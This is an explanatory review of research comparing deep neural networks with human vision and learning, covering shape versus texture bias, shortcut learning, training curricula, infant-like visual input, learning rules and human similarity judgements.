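Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and explained human shape judgements that earlier models had mostly failed to explain. Two years later, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that trained networks could not classify outlines or pictures of glass figurines, though they did recognise some silhouettes. When the researchers rearranged a silhouette so that its local edges survived but its overall shape didn't, the networks gave the same labels as before, while human accuracy fell to 28%. When they made small changes along the contour instead, the networks failed but people still recognised the objects easily.

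Outlines and silhouettes look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, so a network might fail on them because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), designed the cue-conflict test to avoid this problem. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. These pictures have natural-looking surfaces, but their shape and texture indicate different categories. People saw each picture briefly and chose from 16 categories, and the networks' answers were mapped to the same 16.

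The score counts only the decisions that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network classifies 1,200 such pictures and gives the shape's category for 300, the texture's category for 500 and some unrelated category for 400. Its shape bias is 300 ÷ 800, or 37.5%, because the measure excludes the 400 wrong answers. A much worse network, with 30 shape decisions, 50 texture decisions and 1,120 wrong answers, would have the same shape bias.

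People's shape bias was 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and VGG-16 17.2%. All three were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network, had a shape bias of about 22% after ordinary training and 81% after training on the repainted pictures. The network trained on ordinary photographs had the right label in its top five for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures, whereas the network trained on repainted pictures did so for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, with no further training.

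Larger networks later came close to people on this score without repainted data. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about four billion images. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reached 99% that year with Imagen, a network trained to generate pictures from text. To use it as a classifier, they added random noise to a test picture and had the network remove the noise once for each possible caption, such as "a photo of a cat". They took the caption that gave the most accurate restoration as the network's answer.

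| Observer | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, labels | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 22% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet, labels | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | repainted ImageNet, labels | 81% |
| ViT-22B | about 4 billion images, labels | 87% |
| People | | 96% |
| Imagen | captioned images, removing noise | 99% |

Shape bias in networks that answer questions about pictures even depends on the wording of the question. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one such network's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt. Shape bias therefore describes what a network is doing on a particular task more than what it can see.

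### Recognising a whole shape

The shape-bias score is a ratio, so it can be high even when recognition is poor. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, used three-dimensional computer models of objects, with their outlines filled with the texture of something else. Five top-performing networks had a texture bias of 44%, and so a shape bias of 56%, which suggests that they leaned slightly towards shape. But they identified the object correctly by its shape in only 35% of trials, and by its texture in 27%. People got 87% by shape and 56% by texture. People were told which cue to go by and the networks weren't, but that can't explain the gap in shape recognition, because the human 87% exceeds the networks' shape and texture answers combined.

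In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert and colleagues rejected the forced choice between cues and instead weakened shape, texture or colour one at a time. They then measured how much the accuracy of people and networks fell. On this test, convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear or the corner of a window, and not on texture. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is partly about what counts as texture, since a patch of fur is hard to separate from a small piece of contour in the style-transfer pictures. The result also fits a 2018 finding by Baker and colleagues that networks kept their answers as long as the local edges survived.

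If networks can use local shape, the next question is how well they combine the pieces. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair are made from the same pieces, arranged to look like two different kinds of object. A network that only tallies local patterns gives the same answer to both pictures, so it can't get both right.

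The researchers tested 86 networks, and the scores varied widely. The best were large transformers trained without labels or on captioned pictures, including DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP. These networks' performance collapsed when the researchers blocked connections between distant parts of the image. High shape bias doesn't guarantee a good score on such a test, because a network can classify by outline whenever the cues conflict and still represent the outline poorly.

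Broken outlines give a similar result. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks tried to recognise objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, drawn as scattered fragments. The group's 2025 paper on the experiment reports that people did well with very few fragments, while most networks were barely above chance. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. People also did better with short lines that followed the contour than with dots, and networks that showed the same advantage recognised more objects.

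The broadest comparison so far appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes three of the alterations. One reduced objects to solid black silhouettes, another showed only patches of their texture, such as fur, and the third filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal detail but not its usual outline.

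None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, every network did worse than people. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions that networks mistook some altered pictures for crossword puzzles, which are one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

This does not contradict a shape bias of 87% or 99%, because the two tests measure different things. In a cue-conflict picture, the shape competes with a misleading texture, and the score leaves out every picture on which the network recognises neither. A silhouette has no competing texture, and every wrong answer counts. The *iScience* study also tested the whole pattern of performance across several alterations, which is much harder to match than one average.

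According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), chatbots that accept images can name an outline drawing of a banana or a silhouette of a bear, but struggle to identify geometric shapes or separate two overlapping ones. Neurologists have described this combination in people, but it is extremely rare. Katherine Storrs, one of the researchers, suggests that it arises in chatbots because their training data contain many named objects but few captions that describe the length or position of a line.

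*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) evaluates the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The networks learned from sequences of images of the same scene from different viewpoints, together with information about how the camera moved. This training encourages a network to work out the shape of the back of an object, which training on single labelled photographs does not.

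### Why networks settle for local patterns

The corner rule for stars and moons is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut: a rule that works on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures and fails when conditions change. Shortcuts also occur in medical imaging. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify the hospital an image came from, partly from the metal markers that radiographers place on the patient. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so the hospital helped predict whether a patient had it. The network did worse on X-rays from a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

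Training encourages networks to rely on shortcuts. With the usual loss, the push to raise the correct category's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that category. At p = 0.1, the push is 0.9. If fur alone has raised p to 0.99 for a picture of a cat, the push is 0.01, or 90 times weaker, and the network gets almost no signal to learn the cat's shape. The feature that lowers the loss fastest therefore tends to keep the network from learning the others, even if they are just as reliable.

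Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the preference for texture mainly to the training images and how researchers alter them. When trained on cue-conflict pictures, convolutional networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. For networks trained on ImageNet, changing the image alterations had a much larger effect than changing the architecture or the objective. The usual training program crops a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it to full size. Such a crop may show only fur and no outline, but its label is still "cat". With larger crops, and with random blur, noise and colour changes that make texture less reliable, the networks classified by shape most of the time. Starting training on blurred pictures, to imitate infants' eyesight,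 can also push a network towards shape.

Hermann and colleagues also found that they could decode shape from the hidden layers of networks that based their decisions on texture. Training had not pushed these networks to use the shape information they contained.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, takes the opposite position, that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks (in which signals only travel upwards through the layers) is rooted in their architecture. On this view, neither more data nor more image alterations will remove it, and vision systems need new designs that combine information across the whole image. The *iScience* results give this some support, since networks of many kinds fell short on silhouettes. But the strict version goes too far, because Doshi (2025) found that feed-forward convolutional networks that couldn't join aligned edges into long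 contours after ordinary object-recognition training learned to do so with further training. This training worked best when the area of the image that each unit covers grew gradually from layer to layer. So the architecture affects how easily a network learns to combine distant parts of an image, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

People and networks can behave differently even when they learn from the same data. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks new categories of artificial objects. Some categories differed in shape and also in another feature, such as the colour or position of a small part, and sometimes the other feature was the better predictor. People still relied on shape and mostly overlooked the better predictor. When shape did not predict the category, many people failed to learn the categories. The networks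 relied on the other feature, and did so more as it became more predictive. This held even for networks that were first trained to have a shape bias and then had their convolutional layers frozen.

A network's shape bias therefore seems to reflect which features were useful in its training, and a new task can override it quickly. People's preference is harder to change, but it could still be learned, because every participant was an adult with decades of experience in which shape had been a good guide to what things are. Experiments with toddlers suggest that some of it is learned. In 2002, Smith and colleagues spent several weeks of play teaching 17-month-olds names for objects grouped strictly by shape. The children then extended new names by shape too, earlier than children normally do, and their vocabularies grew faster outside the laboratory.

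Brain scans complicate the contrast between people and networks. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) showed people a photograph of an object alongside synthetic pictures that contained the same complex features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object. But the researchers could not make the same choice using scans of the brain regions that respond most strongly to particular categories, such as faces or animals, or using networks trained on ImageNet, because both barely distinguished the real object from the scrambled pictures.

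The same recordings could predict how people categorised pictures, so the scans were not simply too noisy. A readout fitted to each image recovered some information about arrangement, so the regions do contain it. Jagadeesh and Gardner conclude that this part of the brain supplies a flexible set of texture-like features, which later stages combine into objects. An ImageNet network may then be a fair model of those features but a poor model of how people use them. This would also explain how a network that predicts responses in IT cortex well can still classify a cat as an elephant.

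### Starting assumptions in thought

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) claim that people learn quickly because they start with the right kind of assumptions. By two months, infants expect objects to persist when hidden, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. Soon afterwards they treat other people as agents with goals. Lake and colleagues call this early knowledge "start-up software", and leave open whether children are born with it or acquire it very early. People build on it with causal models, which represent how things produce their effects, and by combining known parts into new wholes. Lake and colleagues thought that networks of the time mostly recognised patterns.

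Lake and colleagues' main example is Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes before the temperature drops too far. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned games by trial and error, had about 924 hours of play, while the people it was compared with had two hours. It still reached less than a tenth of the human score. Lake and colleagues also point out that a person can easily switch to a different goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or helping a friend to do well, whereas DQN would have to start training again.

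Later systems needed much less practice. In 2021, EfficientZero's median score across 26 Atari games beat the human benchmark after two hours of play on each, though it did not beat the benchmark on every game. It learned a model of how each game responds to the player's moves and used that model to plan. The result supports Lake and colleagues' claim that models matter, and is evidence that programmers don't have to write the model by hand.

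Networks have also learned some physics from video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained a network called V-JEPA to predict a representation of the hidden parts of videos, rather than their pixels. They then showed it pairs of short clips that differed only in whether a physical law held. In the impossible clip, an object might vanish behind a screen or change shape. They used the network's prediction error as a measure of surprise, much as psychologists use the time an infant spends looking. On a standard set of such clips, the impossible one gave the larger error 98% of the time. A network trained on about a week of video, less than the some 700 hours a two-month-old has been awake, still scored above chance. The Zero-shot World Model also learned from children's video to predict simple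 collisions and pushes.

Neither network had built-in rules about objects, so a network can learn to expect objects to persist by predicting video. That weakens the case that this expectation must be innate. It does less to weaken Lake and colleagues' other point, because noticing an impossible event requires less than using physical knowledge to explain one or to reach a new goal.

Combining known parts in new ways has been the hardest test for networks. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and that networks offer no reason to expect this. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and a network on a small invented language. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep"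 means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. The full task has several words that, like "fep", act on other words, and some test phrases combine them in ways the examples never show.

People's answers matched the rules 80.7% of the time. Their mistakes followed patterns. Some people translated each word into one circle and ignored what "fep" does, and others kept the circles in the order of the words when the rules called for a different order.

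Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, with nothing built in for handling rules, on 100,000 small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own invented grammar, and the same words meant different things from one puzzle to the next. The network had to work out the meanings from each puzzle's examples and recombine them, because memorising that "dax" is red in one puzzle didn't help with the others. After training, it answered new puzzles by the rules 82.4% of the time and made the same kinds of mistake as people.

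The experiment counters one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments by showing that a network can learn to recombine parts without a built-in mechanism for it. Two features of the training limit what we can conclude about people from it. Lake and Baroni chose puzzles that all reward this skill, so the bias is still there, but in the data instead of the architecture. They also put human-like mistakes into some of the training answers, so the network's errors resemble people's partly because it was trained on similar ones. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well.

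Children don't practise on thousands of invented grammars as the network did, although they do hear the same words in new combinations in ordinary speech. The network handled new words in familiar kinds of sentence almost perfectly, but failed on sentences with more complicated structures than any in its training.

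## What signals learning uses and in what order

Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words because it was trained on puzzles that required that skill. Unlike a child, an image network in ordinary training gets one of 1,000 labels with every picture and sees the pictures in shuffled order, sharp and in full colour from the start. Its weights are adjusted by backpropagation, which a brain probably can't carry out. Researchers can change these features one at a time and check whether the network ends up more like people.

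### Eight labels instead of a thousand

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn from rewards, said in 2025 that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", since squirrels learn about the world without going to school. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) accepts that learning from literal labels doesn't happen in nature, but argues that learning is driven by a signal that measures how wrong the current guess is. This signal doesn't require a teacher if the right answer is already in the data, as when a network fills in a hidden part of a picture.

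Even if a child's brain gets some kind of correction, there is little evidence that it is detailed enough to separate 1,000 categories. Children distinguish living from non-living things well before they can tell similar kinds of animals apart. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested how coarse a network's training labels can be.

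To make the labels, they ran about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through a network that was already trained, such as CLIP, and recorded its representation of each one. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Every picture gets a score on each of these components. Splitting the pictures at the median score on the first component gives two classes, splitting them again at the median of the second gives four, and a third split gives eight. A picture that scores above the median on the first component, below it on the second and above it on the third has the code 1, 0, 1, and its label is:

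4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 5

One of eight labels carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for one of 1,000.

Mehta and Bonner trained small convolutional networks from random weights on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes, and an otherwise identical network on the usual 1,000 labels. Without fitting any mapping, they compared the networks' similarity structures with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques, brain scans of eight people and the THINGS similarity judgements.

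Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with higher visual cortex in both species at least as well as the 1,000-class network did, and they agreed with human similarity judgements much better. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people better than every other model tested, including CLIP, and did better than the 1,000-class network on 82% of the 1,854 objects. A network trained on 10,000 photographs with coarse labels also agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on a million. The pattern held for larger convolutional networks and for a vision transformer.

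Coarse labels don't help if they group pictures by the wrong properties. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same splitting procedure to raw pixels, which differ mostly in properties such as brightness, the networks trained on those labels agreed with visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. They also could not reproduce the benefit of coarse labels by keeping only the leading components of the 1,000-class network.

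The main qualification is that most of the labels came from pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. A 3-bit label says little about any one picture, but the labels together show CLIP's main boundaries between pictures. The network that needed only 10,000 photographs therefore benefited indirectly from CLIP's far larger training set.

Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand using three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet category to a class, and the researchers corrected its choices. The network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on visual cortex and beat it on human judgements, though it did slightly worse than the network trained with CLIP's labels. So the effect doesn't depend on a pretrained network, but someone still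 has to know which distinctions matter to people.

Part of the advantage of coarse training may come from the scoring method. Human judgements in THINGS separate broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. Coarse training pushes such groups far apart in the network, which raises its score when the comparison counts every unit equally. The gain is still informative because coarse training, unlike alignment training, never uses the human judgements. People also go on to learn much finer distinctions than eight classes can teach.

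Researchers don't yet know where a baby would get such a signal. Mehta and Bonner suggest several pathways that could carry broad category information back to visual cortex, including connections from the thalamus, which are already organised at birth. Brain scans of two-month-olds also show distinct responses to several categories. Neither the proposed pathways nor the scans show that the brain uses this information to train its visual system.

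### Shuffled pictures and one-way streams

A child experiences each moment once and in order, with months at home before the first day at school. Researchers instead shuffle a network's training images, because networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what the network learned before.

A network with only two weights can get worse at one task when trained on another. Its output is the sum of each input times its weight, and both weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally and stops when each is 0.5. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the output should be 0. Training on B after A lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second at 0.5, because the second input is 0. The output for task A falls from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both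 tasks, and training that alternates between the tasks reaches them.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on simple sums. After it had learned to add one, training it to add two quickly ruined its earlier learning. Shuffling the training examples prevents this because every batch then contains both kinds of sum. An influential theory from 1995 proposes that the brain achieves a similar mixture through the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly and replays them so that the cortex can learn slowly from old and new together.

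Training on a one-way stream of data doesn't always cause severe forgetting. The Zero-shot World Model performed well when trained on one, perhaps because the same rooms and objects kept reappearing in the child's recordings.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the order of training examples affects people and networks in the same task. In the human experiment, 207 adults sorted eight cartoon bugs into good and bad, with feedback after each answer. The bugs differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature, such as the wings, correctly sorted six of them, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but the order varied by group. One group saw no exceptions at first and more as training went on, another saw exceptions become rarer, and a third saw a constant random mix.

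For each person, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of bugs, one at a time. They then worked out which strategy best explained each learner's answers in a final test without feedback.

| Order of training | People who learned rule and exceptions | Networks that did | People who used the rule alone | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
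| Random mix | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

The learning curves were also similar. With the random mix, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block of 48 trials, worse than guessing, because many were applying the rule to them. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44%, a little later, and then recovered.

Some of this resemblance comes from fitting, because the team chose the networks' learning rate, the amount of random noise in their hidden units and their rate of careless answers to match people's average accuracy. But the team did not fit the strategies, and starting with the rule helped networks learn the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise tested.

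The networks forgot more than people did. Learning the exceptions last lowered their accuracy on the bugs that follow the rule by about two percentage points, whereas people improved on both the rule-following bugs and the exceptions. When exceptions became rarer during training, the networks ended up 13 points worse on them than with the random mix. Retraining every network with an extra block of mixed trials at the end removed both losses, so they came from what the networks had seen most recently. The benefit of starting with the rule remained, but it fell from six points to four.

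Rubruck and colleagues explain that benefit by what happens to neglected features. A network that starts with small weights first learns the feature that explains most of the answers. The others then produce almost no activity in the hidden units, so the error signal that could revive them is weak. The researchers measured this narrowing with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a representation uses:

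participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3 if it spreads evenly over three.

To test the explanation, they first trained networks on different bugs, using a rule based on either one feature or a combination of two. The participation ratio was then 1.09 for the one-feature group and 2.93 for the two-feature group. When both groups moved on to the task with exceptions, starting with the rule improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points in the one-feature group and 1.8 points in the two-feature group. This difference disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the hidden layer frozen, so it depended on how the first task had changed the representations.

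People showed a similar pattern when another 1,027 participants went through the same two stages. Starting the main task with the rule raised the share who mastered the exceptions by the end of training from 42% to 79% after the one-feature rule, and from 51% to 73% after the two-feature rule. The researchers had no direct measure of people's representations, so they inferred from reaction times which features people were attending to.

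All these participants were adults, so the result may not apply to children. Rubruck and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which holding back the exceptions helped adults but not children. They suggest that adults have more to unlearn.

### Starting with blurred, grey pictures

A baby's early experience is also limited by eyesight, as newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) compiled decades of measurements of how human eyesight changes from birth to age 25. They used these to degrade a network's training pictures less and less as training went on. In one version, each pass through the pictures represented two months of life.

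The program applies three changes. It blurs each picture according to how sharply a person of that age can see. It also mixes the picture with a grey copy:

picture shown = (1 − S) × grey picture + S × colour picture

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. For contrast, it breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deletes those too weak for a person of that age to detect. All the test pictures were sharp and in full colour.

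Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs of 565 kinds of object. With ordinary pictures, it had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Infant-like training tuned for accuracy raised the shape bias to 70% and the accuracy to 65.0%. Tuning it for shape instead raised the shape bias to 90%, about the same as that of four-year-olds, with some loss of accuracy.

Lu and colleagues then tested every combination of the three changes. Low contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, blur alone gave 41%, blur with reduced colour gave 44%, and all three together gave 85%. The large effect of contrast was unexpected because most earlier work had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues explain it by showing that the strong, broad waves in a picture carry an object's overall form, while the weak ones add little more than texture. Deleting the weak waves therefore leaves the network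 with form to learn from.

Results for blur and colour, without contrast, fit this finding. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes earlier experiments in which moving from blurred to clear pictures raised shape bias only modestly. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, also found a modest rise with self-supervised training on video from child S. Their training started with blurred, greyish frames and encouraged the network to represent neighbouring frames similarly. Across four networks, shape bias was 0.1 to 9 percentage points higher than after standard training, and it never reached 50%. The test covered only three kinds of object, and one of the four networks got worse at recognising silhouettes.

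Infant-like training had a clearer effect on networks' performance on corrupted images. In a separate experiment with videos of single objects, Cai and colleagues measured errors on images that were noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted. Networks trained from grey to colour scored 84.8 (lower is better), compared with 90.8 for those trained in full colour throughout and 94.1 for those trained from colour to grey. Networks shown the same range of colours in shuffled order scored 87.3, so about half of the improvement over full colour came from the variety of images and the rest from their order.

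Order also affected how much the network relied on shape. When Lu and colleagues assigned the ages at random instead of in sequence, the network was trained with the same degradations but based fewer of its decisions on shape.

### Replacing backpropagation

Whatever the pictures, labels and order, nearly all these networks learned by backpropagation, which many neuroscientists doubt the brain could use. It calculates each unit's share of the blame for a wrong answer from the errors of the units above it:

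error of a unit = slope of its response × sum of (weight to a unit above × that unit's error)

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) summarises the usual objections to backpropagation as an account of how brains learn. Backpropagation has to send the error back through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, and there is no known way for a brain to keep the two sets matched. It also needs a single error signal that starts at the output and reaches the whole network, and separate periods for processing a picture and for sending the error back.

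Several alternatives avoid some of these requirements. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the weights change according to the local prediction error. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which neuroscientists have observed in real nerve cells, strengthens a connection if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens it if the order is reversed.

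Leutenegger trained the same small convolutional network with each rule on 8,000 tiny pictures from ten categories. He then compared the networks' similarity structures with those in brain scans of three people viewing 720 photographs. The table gives the rank correlation for V1, the first stage of visual cortex, and for the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects.

| Learning rule | Accuracy on new pictures | Agreement with V1 | Agreement with object region |
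|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |

In the object region, three of the four trained networks did better than the untrained one, but the differences between learning rules were too small to distinguish from chance. Backpropagation also trained the last layers of the spike-timing and predictive-coding networks, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of each rule.

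Surprisingly, the untrained network agreed best with V1. This seemed to show that architecture alone makes a network resemble early vision and that training only weakens the resemblance. A follow-up that November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), traced the advantage to a choice in the analysis. Each measurement point in a brain scan has its own average response, so the patterns for all pictures share a common profile. If the analyst doesn't subtract that profile, the comparison mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives V1 overall, which depends on its contrast. The untrained network's similarity structure depends even more on overall response strength, so it scores well.

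Of 28 ways to run the analysis on the same scans, five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured backpropagation and 14 were inconclusive. When a fitted mapping replaced the similarity comparison, backpropagation beat both the untrained network and the other three learning rules on these scans. In a second dataset, it beat the untrained network for all eight people.

The closer match between V1 and networks trained with backpropagation is still weak evidence that the brain learns in a similar way. A simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. The networks were also far smaller than the ones researchers usually compare with the brain, and the learning rules that matched V1 less well also produced less accurate networks. Even the best match would not answer the objections to backpropagation as a description of how brains learn,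 because different learning rules can produce similar representations.

### From a change in a network to a claim about people

If two networks differ only in their labels, the labels caused any reliable difference in their scores, but this doesn't show that people are the way they are for the same reason. Training on repainted pictures, on billions of photographs or at low contrast can each give a network a human-like shape bias, and children don't get the first two. Low contrast is therefore a candidate explanation for children's preference for shape, but the evidence for it has to come from children.

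The effects of separate changes don't simply add up. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, training that combined grey-to-colour, blur-to-sharp and similar representations for neighbouring frames scored 72.0 on corrupted pictures, while each change alone scored between 84 and 87. In the bug task, the benefit of a good order depended on what the learner had studied before. An experiment that changes one factor therefore measures its effect only under that experiment's other conditions. In most of this work, the learner is a network that is unlike a child in every other respect.

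Attributing a network's match with the brain to learning also requires a comparison with an untrained network. Mehta and Bonner found that training made little difference in early visual cortex, and that an untrained network agreed best with V1 in macaques. They used a similarity comparison there, so Leutenegger's result is a reason to check the V1 finding with a fitted mapping too. The trained networks' advantage in higher visual cortex is easier to attribute to training, because the untrained network scored far lower there.

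The bug experiment comes closest to supporting a claim about people because it changed the same factor in both people and networks. Nobody can do that with infant vision, since it would mean giving newborns sharp eyesight. The nearest substitute is studying children born with cataracts, who start seeing after surgery with sharper vision than a newborn has. Some of them have lasting difficulty noticing changes in the arrangement of facial features, as the blur-first theory predicts. But these children also had almost no patterned vision for their first weeks or months, and that gap, rather than the missing blur, could explain their difficulty.

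## How networks and people organise what they see

A network trained by any method represents some pictures as close together and others as far apart. People also judge some pictures to be more alike than others. A network and a person can agree about which pictures show dogs and still disagree about whether a dog is more like a fish or a rug.

### Why a lizard can end up among the plants

People sort things at several levels at once, so the same creature is a Dalmatian, a dog, an animal and a living thing. Recordings from the human brain show a similar hierarchy, with a broad division between living and non-living things and finer groupings within it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025) argue that vision networks capture relations between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, much better than relations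 between distant ones, such as dogs and fish. One vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared a colour, texture or background.

The usual loss helps to explain this. Suppose a network puts a probability of 0.7 on the correct label for a picture of a lizard. The loss is 0.36 whether the remaining 0.3 goes to another kind of lizard or to a cabbage. Training therefore pushes lizards far enough from cabbages to tell them apart, but doesn't pull lizards towards dogs. ImageNet also requires the network to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, but has no label for "animal". Self-supervised training that matches altered copies of the same photograph also gives no direct signal about how a lizard relates to a dog. This explanation fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that eight broad classes produced more human-like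 similarities than 1,000 narrow ones.

### The Levels dataset

To measure the problem, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a set of odd-one-out choices called Levels. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473 after removing those who failed attention checks, often answered too slowly or didn't finish. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet. The researchers drew the photographs evenly from 717 broad categories because dogs and birds would otherwise have dominated.

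Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, such as a lizard, a plant and a chair. Fine triplets show three pictures from a single category, such as three dogs of the same breed. Boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on boundary triplets, 3.1 on fine ones and 3.3 on coarse ones.

The researchers measured agreement between people by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four. The table shows this agreement alongside the scores of networks not trained on human similarity judgements. Guessing would score 33%.

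| System | Training | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| ViT-B (medium) | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-S (small) | ImageNet labels | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| CapPa | writing captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | matching images and text | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet without labels | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
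| DINOv2 | more images, no labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | text and images | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text and images | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement between people | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

ViT-L did hardly better than guessing on coarse triplets, but on boundary triplets it scored above the level of agreement between people. It could do so because the researchers scored networks against the majority answer of all five participants, which is steadier than any one person's answer. Most networks trained with labels, or by matching images to text, came fairly close to the level of agreement between people on boundary triplets.

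Networks are good at recognising that two pictures belong to the same category, but they often disagree with people about how the members of a category differ. Only DINOv1 came close to people on the fine triplets. This suggests that networks may get some of the local structure wrong as well as the global structure.

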